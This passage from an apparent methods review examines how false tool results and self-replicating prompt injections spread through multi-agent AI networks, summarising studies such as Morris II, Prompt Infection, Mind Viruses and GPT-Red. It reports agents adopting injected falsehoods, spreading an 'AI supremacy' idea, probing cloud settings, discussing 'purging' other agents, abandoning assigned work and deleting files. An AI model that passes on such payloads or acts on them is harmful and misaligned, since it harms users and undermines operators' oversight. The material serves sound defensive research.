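None of these figures is an adoption rate. Of the 286 spoiled tasks, 157 failed because the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. In 135 of those, the answer also contained values that the correct result didn't support, which looks like adoption. But in another 39 tasks, the agent refused to answer. An agent that asks for London's weather, gets Manchester's and declines to give a forecast has failed the task without treating the wrong result as true.

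### What counts as adoption

Adoption needs a definition that doesn't depend on the final score. Gurram's first version reported how often an error that had changed a run led to a wrong answer, but the scoring program counted a wrong answer as one of the signs that the error had changed the run. The rate was therefore partly circular, and Gurram withdrew it.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines what it means for an agent to adopt a single false claim. An agent adopts the claim if its output asserts or logically entails it. An agent also adopts the claim if its conclusion or action would no longer hold if the claim were removed from its input or negated, which the paper calls implicit reliance. For example, the writer's phrase "nearly forty years in business" depends on the 1987 date without stating it.

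Searching the output for "1987" therefore fails in both directions:

| Sentence in the draft | Contains "1987"? | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| The company opened in 1987. | Yes | Yes |
| The company opened two years before the Berlin Wall fell. | No | Yes |
| The company has been in business for 39 years. | No | Yes |
| One source gives 1987, but this is a misprint for 1978. | Yes | No |
| A 2019 brochure says, "We opened in 1987." | Yes | Depends on whether the writer vouches for it |
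| The company moved to larger premises in 1987. | Yes | No |

Gurram's data suggest that searching for the substituted value can miss many errors. In runs where the corrupted call went through without an error, the value appeared in only 22.1% of the answers, far below the error rate for such runs. For example, an agent can report Manchester's temperature as London's without writing "Manchester". Xie and colleagues accept that matching words isn't a complete test, and they exclude mentions that explicitly reject or negate the claim. Some studies of self-replicating prompts look for planted text in an agent's memory file, which has a similar weakness.

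The second branch of Xie and colleagues' definition misses some cases in which an agent uses a false claim to reach its answer. Suppose the client asks whether the company is at least 30 years old, and the writer subtracts the false year, 1987, from 2026, gets 39 and answers only "yes". The answer would still be yes with the correct year, 1978. Because the conclusion holds without the false claim, the answer doesn't count as reliance.

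*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for single agents that use tools, avoids this by looking at what the agent treats as true at each step. A dependent use is any message, tool call or handoff whose content depends on the fact in question, whether the agent has that fact right or wrong. It is a faulty reliance if it treats the false value, or anything derived from it, as true. The agent has adopted the fault in any run with at least one faulty reliance. By this definition, the writer has adopted the fault if its working shows "39 years", whatever the client asked.

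This seems the better rule for tracing how an error spreads, since the next agent may use the 39 years for something else. It sensibly excludes an agent that searches for "company founded 1987" to check the date. But a writer that calls the date unconfirmed and then schedules a fortieth-anniversary feature for 2027 has adopted the error, because it acted on the date despite the caveat.

### Language-model judges

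Experimenters often use another language model to apply these definitions to thousands of runs. That model also makes mistakes, so they need to know how many it makes and of what kind.

Gurram scored the same 1,085 pairs in several ways. A fixed program measured the 22.0-point rise. It checks which tools ran, with which arguments, what they changed, and whether the values in the answer match the correct tool result. A majority vote of three language models gave a rise of 2.5 points, which is within its margin of error of zero. Simple word matching gave a fall of 3.2 points, which would imply that the fault helped.

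The main problem was that the benchmark's reference texts described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") but didn't contain the right answer, so a judge couldn't tell whether the temperature was correct. The panel marked about two thirds of the answers wrong in both clean and faulty runs.

People did badly with the same references. Three annotators labelled 100 runs and agreed closely, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Gurram's program disagreed with their majority on 18 of the 85 runs it could check. A review against the correct tool results supported the program in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none, which suggests that close agreement among judges doesn't make their labels correct. However, only one person did the review, and Gurram had developed the program partly by looking at the same data.

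That caution also applies to the audit by Yu and colleagues, who needed a judge to score agents' text for a model that predicts network-wide error. They took 200 pairs, each with one output from a normal run and one from a faulty run, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Two expensive models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, each used two differently worded prompts to score how much worse each type of error became between the two outputs. Yu and colleagues used the average of the four scores as the reference and measured how closely cheaper models matched it.

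Their measure of agreement is Lin's concordance coefficient, which one can write as

$$\text{concordance} = 1 - \frac{D}{D_0}$$

where $D$ is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the reference score, and $D_0$ is what that average would be if the two sets of scores were uncorrelated. Identical scores give 1. Unlike ordinary correlation, it penalises a judge for getting the size of a change wrong. A judge that always reports exactly half the reference change correlates perfectly with the reference, but its concordance is at most 0.8.

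DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the judge Yu and colleagues chose, scored 0.87 against the reference for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucination. The hallucination score is low, but the reference was also less consistent there, since GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with each other at 0.93 on factual errors and only 0.75 on hallucination. Judgments of source faithfulness (whether a text sticks to its sources) varied more with both the prompt and the model, and Yu and colleagues use them only as a secondary measure. This is a problem for studies of adoption, because a judge that looks for hidden reliance has to answer a similar question about what an agent's text is based on.

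The audit compares models with each other and includes no human labels. Yu and colleagues also state that it doesn't validate the older scores behind their prediction results. A judge that scores how bad an error is may not recognise whether an agent has adopted it, and *SSCBench* provides more direct evidence on recognising adoption.

He et al. had three reviewers independently label 120 faulty runs, with a fourth settling disagreements. The agent had adopted the fault in 88 of the runs. They then tested several automatic judges against these labels. A language model given the run, the tools and the general rules scored 0.64 on F1, which combines the share of adopting runs a judge finds with the share of its positive labels that are right. Adding a description of the specific fault and of what would contradict it raised the score to 0.82.

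A judge that labelled every run as adopted would have scored 0.85, because adoption was so common in the sample. The better-informed model came close to doing this. Among the runs on which it gave a verdict, it labelled 16 of the 20 non-adopting runs and about 87% of the adopting runs as adopted.

It's easy to calculate what this does to a measured adoption rate. If $p$ is the true share of runs that adopt the error, $s$ the share of adopting runs that the judge labels as adopted, and $f$ the share of non-adopting runs that it wrongly labels as adopted, then

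$$\text{measured rate} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

With $s = 0.87$ and $f = 0.80$, the measured rate is 80% if no agent adopts the error and 87% if every agent does. An experimenter could solve the equation for $p$, but a small mistake in $s$ or $f$ would swamp the answer. (The 80% rests on only 20 runs, so it's uncertain too.)

The same judge raised false alarms on only 5 of 32 clean runs. It apparently detected that something was wrong in a run but not whether the agent had relied on it. Testing a judge only on clean runs would miss this weakness, its worst, so the experimenter also needs faulty runs in which the agent resisted the error. The automatic procedure that He and colleagues developed worked better. It first finds every place where an agent refers to the affected fact and then classifies each one, and it matched the human verdict on adoption in 111 of the 120 runs.

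### Whether the agent saw evidence against the error

Suppose the judge is accurate and the researcher did adopt 1987. The researcher may have read the correct year in the register and ignored it, which is a failure to use evidence. Or it may have seen no year but 1987, which is at most a failure to look for evidence. He and colleagues built *SSCBench* to distinguish these cases.

They first specify what counts as valid counterevidence. It must come from a source at least as authoritative as the one that carried the error, and it must concern the same entity and the same state or request. The injector must not have altered it to agree with the error. It must also be enough to contradict the error, given the information the agent already has. For example, a register entry that gives 1978 as the company's founding year would qualify, but an entry for a sister company or the date the company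 changed its legal form would not.

They then record when four things happen in each run:

- $T_F$, when the error reaches the agent
- $T_E$, when the counterevidence is completely visible to the agent
- $T_S$, when the agent first uses the affected fact, rightly or wrongly
- $T_U$, when the agent first relies on the false version

If $T_E$ comes before $T_S$, the agent had the evidence in time. If the researcher receives 1987 at step 3, writes "39 years" at step 5 and opens the register at step 7, the evidence came late. If the researcher never opens the register, the evidence is absent.

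He and colleagues used simulated airline and retail customer service tasks from the existing benchmark τ-bench. They created 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults, and included a case only if they could show that a permitted series of actions would reveal the counterevidence before the error's first use. Five agent configurations attempted the cases, each facing a fault only in tasks it had first solved without one. Three of the configurations repeated each case up to three times. This produced 1,191 runs with an injected fault, and the error reached the agent in 1,189 of them.

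The main results come from the first repetition:

| Fault | What the injector does | What contradicts it | Evidence seen before first use | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | Moves a return flight to an earlier date | The outbound flight in the same reply, which now leaves after the return | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
| PaySource | Changes the category of a payment method | The payment identifier in the same reply | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
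| ItemOption | Gives an ordered item a different option | The product record, once the agent can match it to the item | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 |
| WriteEffect | Blocks a change to a booking but reports success | Another look at the booking | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

(The adoption count for ItemOption leaves out control cases, and the 57 for WriteEffect is the sum over the five configurations.)

In ReturnDate, every agent saw a round trip whose return date came before its departure date, and every agent used the wrong date anyway. The visible evidence was enough to reveal the error, but only to an agent that compared the two dates. A sentence such as "this date is wrong" from an authoritative source would also count as evidence seen in time, but it would surely have had a different effect. Failures that He and colleagues put in the same category can therefore differ in how obvious the contradiction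 was.

WriteEffect resembles the blocked edit that a tool reports as saved. Agents adopted the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those 101 runs, the agent never saw the unchanged booking. In 17, it saw the booking before first using the false report, typically by telling the customer that the change had gone through. In the remaining 27, it saw the booking only afterwards.

The adoption count therefore supports some claims and not others:

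| Claim about WriteEffect | Runs that can test it | Runs in which it held |
|---|---|---|
| The agent relied on the false report | 141 | 101 (72%) |
| The agent relied on it and saw the contradicting booking at some point | 84 | 44 (52%) |
| The agent relied on it after seeing the contradicting booking | 57 | 17 (30%) |

The 72% is more than double the figure that shows how often agents ignore contradictions. The agent adopted the report in all 84 runs where it hadn't seen the booking in time. (The 84 runs in the table are a different set.) It is debatable whether this is a fault in the agent. Reading back every change takes time, and most success messages are true. But the agent could have checked, because He and colleagues had excluded the cases in which it couldn't.

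The difference between configurations is even larger. DeepSeek-v4-pro adopted the false report in all 30 of its runs, while GPT-5.6-luna adopted it in only one of 29. In every run, GPT-5.6-luna looked at the booking again before using the report, but DeepSeek-v4-pro never did. The totals therefore don't show whether DeepSeek-v4-pro is more gullible, because it never saw the contradicting evidence. GPT-5.6-terra also adopted the report in all 25 of its runs, though in 20 of them it looked at the booking only after using the report.

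Since the agents decided whether to look, the comparison between 30% and 100% doesn't prove that seeing the booking prevents adoption. Careful agents may be both more likely to look and better at reasoning. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which He and colleagues removed an interface cue that encouraged agents to read the booking back. In 115 matched pairs, the number of runs in which agents had the evidence in time fell from 54 to none, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. They caution that the cue may also have affected adoption in other ways.

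The timing can also differ between runs of the same case. In 11 of 89 groups of runs that repeated the same case with the same configuration, the category changed between runs, for example from timely evidence to late. An experimenter therefore has to establish the timing separately for each run.

An agent that adopts an error may later abandon it. In 27 WriteEffect runs, the agent saw the booking only after adopting the false report, and in 26 of them it no longer endorsed the report at the end. In another 17 runs, the agent adopted the report despite already having the evidence, and in 14 of them it still endorsed the report at the end. Agents in the second group may have kept endorsing it because they had already overlooked or misread the evidence. Even when an agent drops the false claim, the booking may remain unchanged, and He and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone corrected it.

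*SSCBench* tests one agent at a time, so applying its distinctions to networks is an inference, though a natural one. Each agent in the company report network would need its own timeline, because the researcher may open the register and see 1978 while the writer receives only the researcher's notes. If three of the four agents end up with 1987, the error has spread, but that doesn't show that any of them disregarded the register.

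In a network, the experimenter must also decide whether a message from another agent counts as counterevidence, a question that rarely comes up with a single agent. He et al. accept only information from the task's authoritative sources, not an agent's own statements. But most of what an agent reads in a network comes from other agents. If the researcher tells the writer that "the register gives 1978", the writer has seen a report of the register entry, not the entry itself. Under a strict reading of the rule, the writer never saw any evidence, although for most practical purposes it had been told. The experimenter has to choose a rule before the runs start, because the choice can move many adoptions from one category to the other.

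## Infection rates in studies of self-replicating prompts

The experimenter plants only the first copy of a self-replicating prompt, and the agents make the rest. Suppose the researcher agent reads a web page that contains such a prompt and copies it into its notes. The writer is exposed to the prompt when it reads the notes, and the checker may then be exposed when it reads the writer's draft. If the researcher ignores the prompt, neither the writer nor the checker is exposed.

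A self-replicating prompt's wording can change as it spreads, and later copies descend from earlier ones that succeeded, which may be unusually persuasive. Experimenters therefore have to check exposure at every contact between agents and define what their "infection rate" measures.

### Four numbers with one name

Suppose the experimenter runs the company report network ten times with the prompt on the web page. The prompt leads agents to pass it on and contains a false claim that the company has won an award. The planner finishes before the search, so it never sees the prompt. The prompt infects the researcher in eight runs, the writer in six of those eight, and the checker in three of those six, which makes 17 infected agents across the ten runs. Ten of them still repeat the claim about the award. The other seven pass on a request to forward the text but omit the award.

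| What the number measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents infected | 17 of 40 agents | 43% |
| Transmission probability per contact | 9 infections in 14 contacts with an infected agent | 64% |
| Share of runs in which the attack reaches its end | 3 of 10 runs | 30% |
| Share of infected agents that still carry the original content | 10 of 17 agents | 59% |

The 14 contacts are the eight in which an infected researcher wrote to the writer and the six in which an infected writer wrote to the checker. The web page's contacts with the researcher don't count because the page isn't an agent. Even the first number is debatable, because leaving out the planner, which couldn't be infected, raises it from 43% to 57%.

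Someone who has to clean up the network needs to know the share of agents infected. If only the last agent can do damage, for example by publishing the report, the share of runs in which the infection reaches that agent matters more. Neither measure can replace the transmission probability, which is needed to estimate spread in a network of a different size.

### The email worm and Prompt Infection

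In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (March 2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented what they called the first worm designed for systems built on generative AI. The worm, which spread between email assistants, was named Morris II after the one that spread across the early internet in 1988. According to TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems*, a hostile email becomes part of the data the recipient's assistant uses to draft replies. When the recipient answers a message, the assistant may copy the hostile text into the reply, which carries it to another person's assistant. In the researchers' tests, the worm also extracted credit card details and social security numbers.

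For a single transmission to occur here, the first assistant has to retrieve the hostile email, its model has to copy the text into a reply, somebody has to send the reply, and the second assistant has to read it. If the first assistant retrieves the email for only one reply in five, the transmission probability can't exceed 20%, even if the model copies the text every time it sees it. A low transmission rate in such a system may therefore be weak evidence of the model's resistance.

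In *Prompt Infection* (October 2024), Lee and Tiwari tested self-replicating prompts inside a single application. The first agent in a line read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents, such as a summariser, an editor and a writer, refined its output. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long superseded. Lee and Tiwari combined 120 user requests with three hostile aims (scams, manipulated content and malware) to make 360 cases. Their success rate is the share of runs in which the last agent produced the hostile output without revealing the prompt.

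To measure what self-replication adds, the researchers ran a second arm with a prompt that didn't copy itself. It led the first agent to give the second agent one instruction, but included nothing to make that instruction spread further. The researchers also varied how much agents could read: agents with shared history saw every earlier message, while those with local history saw only part of what their predecessors had written.

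When all agents shared one history, the self-replicating prompt did better in scams, manipulation and malware. Lee and Tiwari report a gain of 13.92% for GPT-4o and 209%, roughly a tripling, for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Relative gains don't show the starting rate, since a rise from 5% to 15% and one from 30% to 90% are both triplings. The figures are also hard to interpret as spread, because with a shared history the last agent can read the first agent's output directly, so the attack may reach it even if every agent in between ignored the prompt.

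Local history is a cleaner test because an agent can pass on only what has reached it, and the attack ends if one agent drops the prompt. The self-replicating prompt's success was about 20% lower than with shared history, and the other prompt rarely compromised more than two agents. Every agent has to take up the prompt and pass it on, so the success rate also depends on the number of agents in the line. If each does so with a probability of 90%, the attack succeeds in 73% of runs with three agents and 59% with five, even though the agents are equally resistant in both cases.

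Replication can also make an attack less likely to succeed. Data theft required at least three agents: one to read the hostile document, one to retrieve the data and one to write code that sent it out. When more than three agents shared a history, the prompt that didn't replicate succeeded more often, by 8.48% on average. Lee and Tiwari suggest that replication gave each agent an extra task to get wrong.

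The paper reports that GPT-4o ignored 66% of self-replicating attacks and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 9%, although GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the attacks better overall. Both percentages come from a breakdown of why attacks failed, so they are presumably shares of the failed attacks. Without the number of failed attacks on each model, they don't show which model ignored more. If 60 of 100 attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed, it ignored about five. GPT-4o ignored about 13 if 20 of 100 attacks on it failed, but only about four if six failed. Many of the other failed attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo seem to have failed because the model was incompetent, since it often did nothing or made an error. A low infection rate is less reassuring when the agent was trying to comply.

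Lee and Tiwari also simulated a small town in which 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. Here they measured the share of agents infected, which grew almost exponentially at first and then levelled off. Researchers also fit this pattern with equations from epidemiology. The prompt reached every agent by turn 4.7 with 10 agents, by turn 6.3 with 20, and by about turn 10.7 with 50.

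Full infection took 4.7 turns with 10 agents and 10.7 with 50. Lee and Tiwari conclude that spread is more efficient in larger populations, because the number of turns is smaller relative to the number of agents. However, this ratio falls with population size for anything that grows by doubling. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double, so full infection takes at least four turns with 10 agents and six with 50. The measured time rose by six turns while this minimum rose by two, so the result isn't evidence that the prompt became more contagious.

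The agents in the town could also lose the infection. Each recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a language model assigned. GPT-4o gave the prompt an average score of 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. When Lee and Tiwari added text that manipulated the score, the average rose to 10 and the infection persisted. Reports of the share of infected agents therefore need to state when it was measured, since the same agent can count as infected at turn 2 and clean at turn 5.

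### An idea that spreads through a coding team

Earlier self-replicating prompts often relied on a memory system that stored incoming text word for word, so that the software did much of the copying. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied agents that pass on an idea in ordinary messages because another agent has won them over to it. They call such an idea a mind virus. They also used much newer models, erased the agents' conversations between contacts in one of their two settings, and scored the survival of the message separately from its spread. (All four researchers worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and some of the models they tested are Anthropic's.)

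In the first setting, six agents share a coding project. They take jobs from a common queue, work on the same files, send one another private messages and keep a memory file. One agent starts out infected because its standing instructions contain the idea and the aim of spreading it. This agent can only send messages. Each agent runs for 30 turns.

The four ideas were whale welfare, AI welfare, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. Papadopoulos and colleagues class the first two as benign and the last two as misaligned. An automated search selected the wording for its ability to spread, so the results describe some of the most contagious versions the researchers could find. An idea that an agent came up with by chance would probably spread less.

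A language model judge read each agent's memory file at the end and scored it from 0 to 3. Only a 3, meaning that the file clearly advocated the idea, counted as infection. The researchers had also tried judging the whole run and questioning agents afterwards, but found both methods noisy. They warned each agent that its conversation was about to disappear and gave it one last turn to update the file, to encourage it to write down what mattered to it.

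This strict test excludes agents that only discussed whales with a colleague. It can also miss infections, because an agent that promotes an idea for 30 turns without recording it gets the same result as one that refuses on turn 1. DeepSeek V3.2 didn't write the AI welfare idea to memory, which the researchers attribute mainly to a lack of capability.

A model's infection rate depends heavily on the payload. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash were all susceptible to the AI supremacy idea, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. The benign ideas spread much more widely, and Haiku 4.5 readily took up whale welfare. In one run, its agents stopped prioritizing the coding project and wrote plans for software to interpret whale calls.

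Infection didn't usually lead to the most serious actions. Agents went as far as probing the cloud machine's settings in only one of 20 trials of the AI supremacy idea on Gemini 3 Flash. More often they wrote files that would help the idea persist or spread. They also talked fairly often about converting or "purging" other agents that hadn't joined, and some of those conversations were between agents that had both started uninfected.

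The researchers tried two communication graphs. In the fully connected graph, the infected agent could write to all five others. In the graph they call separate, it could write to only one agent, which could write to the rest. Adoption was low in the separate graph because the idea often failed at the second hop, from that agent to the other four.

The graph alone should cause some fall in the infection rate. Suppose an infected agent has a one-half probability of converting each agent it can write to, and only the first agent in the connected team converts others. On average, it infects 2.5 of the five clean agents, or 50%. In the separate graph, the first agent converts its one contact half of the time, and that contact then converts an average of two of the other four. With the same transmission probability, the average is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 agents out of five, or 30%. In the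 experiment, the wording selected for the connected team also didn't adapt well to the second hop.

In the connected team, the original agent did much of the spreading itself. A high infection rate could therefore result from one agent sending the prompt repeatedly, and would not prove that the agents it infected could infect others.

### A chain of agents with no memory of the conversation

The second setting tests this. Two agents start up, each on its own isolated computer, and can exchange messages for a limited number of turns. The conversation is then deleted, and each agent keeps only what it has written to its files. One of these files has more influence than the others because the software inserts it into the agent's standing instructions at every start. To spread, an idea has to get into the files and then lead the agent to raise it in its next conversation with a new agent.

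Papadopoulos and colleagues fix the number of trials at each hop. Ideally, every infected agent would get the same number of new partners, but the number of agents would soon become unmanageable. If 15 targets become infected in a hop of 30 trials, those 15 agents are the senders at the next hop, and each gets two of the 30 new trials. The share of targets infected at each hop estimates the transmission probability at that hop. They followed ideological payloads for up to ten hops.

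Fixing the number of trials keeps the cost constant, but it makes later results depend on chance at earlier hops. In an illustration with six trials per hop, only one target becomes infected at hop 3, so all six trials at the next hop start from that agent's files. If that agent happened to write a garbled version of the prompt, the transmission probability will look low for every target. Papadopoulos and colleagues calculate their error bars given the outcome of the previous hop, and they caution that the overall variation at later hops is probably larger. A chain can also end by chance, since with a transmission probability of 1/6, six trials produce no infection about a third of the time. Estimating how far the chain would otherwise have gone is a separate problem.

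Besides ideologies, they tested four payloads that ask for an action, ranging from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. For these, an agent counted as infected if it performed the action and also stored instructions to spread it. All four spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Infection rates dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed roughly constant.

The researchers also recorded whether a failed transmission was due to the sender, which might not mention the payload, or to the receiver, which might refuse. Their counts make it possible to split the transmission probability in two:

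| Where the sender had the payload | Sender passed it on | Receiver took it up once offered | Transmission probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, planted by the experimenter | 99% | 62% | 61% |
| In the file that feeds its instructions | 77% | 71% | 55% |
| In some other file | 32% | 53% | 17% |

About 88% of the agents infected by others had the payload in the file that feeds their instructions. Those that stored it elsewhere usually failed as senders, because they woke up, overlooked or dismissed the file and never brought the subject up. Changing where an agent may write would thus reduce spread considerably without making any agent more sceptical. (The middle columns follow from the failure counts, and the figures are averages, so they may hide differences between payloads.)

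### When spread tends to grow

A transmission probability on its own doesn't tell anyone whether an infection will grow, because that also depends on how many agents each infected agent meets. If it meets $m$ clean agents and infects each with probability $p$, the reproduction number is

$$R = m\,p$$

The number of infected agents tends to grow from one generation to the next when $R$ is above 1, or in other words when

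$$m > \frac{1}{p}$$

Papadopoulos and colleagues give this rule. If $p = 1/6$, an infected agent that meets six others infects one of them on average and so replaces itself. If each infected agent meets twelve others, the average number of new infections doubles with every generation, and one infected agent leads to an average of 32 in the fifth generation. If each meets only three, the average halves with every generation and falls to 1/32 by the fifth, when nearly every such infection has died out.

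The number of contacts an agent needs for the infection to grow depends on where the payload is stored. In the measured cases, an agent with the payload in the file that feeds its instructions infects 55% of its contacts, so two contacts are enough. An agent that keeps it in another file infects 17% and needs about six contacts.

The rule describes averages, so even a contagious payload can fail early. With $p = 1/6$ and twelve contacts, the first agent infects nobody about 11% of the time. The rule also assumes that the contacts are all different and still uninfected. In a team of six, an infected agent can reach only five other agents, so at $p = 1/6$ the infection isn't expected to grow.

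The most doubtful assumption is that $p$ is the same in the network of interest as in the experiment. A contact in the chain is a private conversation in which two agents can talk for ten or more turns and the target often has nothing else to do. Reading one post among hundreds is a much weaker contact. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the same search found no successful payload there. Agents trusted the posts less, unrelated posts diluted the message, and the agents' own reposts were too weak to infect other agents. The researchers had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash only with a hybrid in which conventional malware overwrote the agent's instructions. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at such spread but no evidence that any had been very successful.

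### Spreading without the message

For the ideological payloads, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured infection and content separately. They counted an agent as infected if its files contained something likely to be passed on, even if it was unrelated to the original idea. To test the content, they let the agent look through its files and then asked it questions designed to bring out the ideology, such as a request for help in an argument about the country concerned. A judge scored each answer from 0 (no trace of the ideology) to 2 (a clear trace).

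For some payloads, the ideology score fell with each hop while the infection rate held steady. A payload about AI welfare began by inviting agents to take a stand on AI rights. Several hops later, the agents were still inviting one another to join a chain of minds, but they had dropped the stand on rights. Another payload began with the dominance of American technology and ended as a remark about the processor type and operating system the agents ran on.

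The idea changed partly because each agent retold it in its own words and tended to make it more palatable. It also changed because the targets' files already contained default instructions about being helpful and direct. Many targets tended not to overwrite these instructions, and the new idea blended with the old text. Payloads that agents copied word for word kept their content much better.

The two scores can therefore give opposite impressions of the same experiment. Suppose 18 of 30 targets at hop 10 are infected, but only three of the 18 still express the ideology. Then 60% of the targets carry something that spreads, and 10% carry what the experimenter planted. The 10% is the relevant figure for someone worried about propaganda, while a network operator needs the 60%, because agents that keep spreading a message without the ideology are still neglecting their work.

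This divergence can't occur with a false founding year, because once the year is gone, nothing is left to trace. A self-replicating prompt can lose its content and still spread, as long as whatever makes agents pass it on remains.

### Models, warnings and the size of the risk

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action payloads. The first agent started with the payload in its instructions, but deleted it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant to them, though somewhat less so when the file that feeds its instructions was left undefined. GPT-5.4, which had been immune to the AI supremacy payload in the coding team, was about as susceptible to them as Haiku 4.5. Newer and more capable models tended to be safer, but not reliably.

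The search had optimised the payloads mainly against Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the other models' low infection rates partly reflect how poorly a payload transfers from one model to another. The evidence for Sonnet 4.6 is better because the researchers also tried to develop a harmless action payload against it directly and failed.

Agents with undefined instructions were infected more easily than those with a job to do. The job seems to have protected them mostly by distraction, since infected agents worked on project files and failed to pass the payload on. Presenting the conversation as part of a social network also lowered the infection rate considerably.

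A short paragraph in the target's instructions warning of ideas that try to spread themselves gave the strongest protection, reducing infection almost to zero. Some warned agents also persuaded their infected partners to remove the payload. The simple growth rule does not account for this recovery, so it overestimates the spread.

A warning might not work against an attacker who knows about it. Lee and Tiwari tested a defence that marked agents' text with a special symbol. It stopped every attack at first, but 76% got through after they adapted the prompt to the symbol. Papadopoulos and colleagues reran their search with the warning in place, and the warning held. This is good evidence that the warning works against their search method, which they acknowledge isn't the strongest possible.

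The researchers conclude that mind viruses are "a real but currently limited risk". A payload is expensive to develop and may fail on the next model. An attacker also often has an easier option. One compromised agent may already give access to the shared computer, and on an open social network the attacker can post the same message many times. The researchers expect mind viruses to become more useful to attackers if companies connect many specialised agents, because an agent with valuable permissions may then be reachable only through several others. Their experiments provide less evidence about such networks, where agents would have long histories and many competing tasks.

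### Self-replicating injections in OpenAI's training

In September 2026, OpenAI reported self-replicating prompts that it had found by training a model, GPT-Red, to look for them. OpenAI describes GPT-Red as an automated attacker that sends a prompt to a GPT model, observes the response and tries again. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), which quotes the September post, OpenAI was using GPT-Red in June to make GPT-5.6 more robust and gave it the additional objective of making the target repeat the prompt in a public output channel.

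In the simplest case described in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), a hidden instruction in an email led an assistant to quote the whole message, including the instruction, in its reply. In another simulated case, an agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the prompt into a file. The targets in the email and file cases were research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, while a more elaborate case on the messaging service Slack used GPT-5.5. OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tool calls.

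Cross also points out that the examples show only one agent copying the prompt and sending it out again. They don't provide a transmission probability, because no second agent had to read the reply and decide what to do. Examples from a search also can't show how often the copying happens. An attacker that tries ten thousand prompts and finds three that work has demonstrated a weakness, but hasn't measured how often agents would copy the prompts a user is likely to encounter.

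To measure infection in the email case, an experimenter would need a second assistant and a control email identical to the original but without the hidden instruction. Some assistants habitually quote the email they are answering, and the control would show how often the reply includes it anyway. The result would also soon be out of date. OpenAI has made self-replication one of the objectives of GPT-Red's attacks during training, and it expects future models to resist such prompts better because they will have encountered them in training.

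## Measuring how many hops an infection survives and how fast it spreads

Papadopoulos and colleagues gave their payloads a fixed number of trials at every hop. In ordinary work, whether another assistant reads an infected assistant's document depends on what people need at the time. A hop count alone therefore doesn't show why an infection went no further. An assistant may have left the payload out of a document, nobody may have opened the document, or the experiment may have ended.

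### Assistants that share only files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistants can't message one another, and each keeps a private memory file. Suppose Alice's assistant reads an infected report and notes the payload in its memory. Some days later it writes the payload into a handover note, which Bob asks his assistant to read. Each hop therefore succeeds only if the first assistant puts the payload into a new file and the second takes it up.

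The researchers tested the payload on 36 simulated office, hospital, household and social-event workflows that they had kept aside while developing it. Each workflow has 3 to 12 assistants, lasts 10 to 20 time steps and starts clean except for one planted file. The researchers ran every workflow twice with each of four models, using the same model for all assistants in a run. They then built three larger workflows, with 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps and three planted files, and ran each once per model.

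The main variant of the payload relied on an outside service to keep the copied text intact from one file to the next. Its rates therefore don't measure how well assistants can copy a long text unaided, and they would probably be lower without the service.

A language model judge examined the assistants' memories and the files they wrote to distinguish two levels of infection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* calls it goal infection when an assistant holds the payload's goal, and full infection when its memory also preserves enough of the instruction to continue the spread. For example, if the goal is to favour a certain soft drink, an assistant that remembers to favour the drink but not to spread the preference has only goal infection.

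The share of agents infected is a percentage of all assistants in the workflow, including the one that reads the planted file. In a workflow of three, the share is 33% even if nothing has passed between assistants.

The researchers measure depth separately. Infection straight from the planted file is hop 1, and $H$ is the deepest hop that a run reaches, or 0 if the planted file infects nobody. Hop survival is the probability that a run gets at least as far as hop $h$:

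$$S(h) = \Pr(H \ge h)$$

The simplest estimate of the chance that an infection reaches a given hop is the share of runs in which it did. If 40 of 100 runs reach hop 3, the observed $S(3)$ is 0.4. The number of hops an infection travels can be a poor guide to the share of assistants it infects. In a network of twelve assistants, a planted file that they all read directly can infect all twelve at hop 1, while an infection that passes along a line of five reaches hop 5 and leaves seven clean.

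### When the simulation ends first

Suppose an assistant at hop 3 writes an infected file in the last time step. The run ends before any agent can read the file, so it is recorded as reaching hop 3. The observed $S(4)$ is then calculated as if the infection had died out there, although it could have spread further in a longer run.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know these patients survived at least until the end of the trial, but not how much longer they will live. Statisticians call such incomplete observations censored, and *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* lists too little follow-up time among the usual reasons for them. Here the observations are right-censored, meaning that the true value is at least as large as the recorded one.

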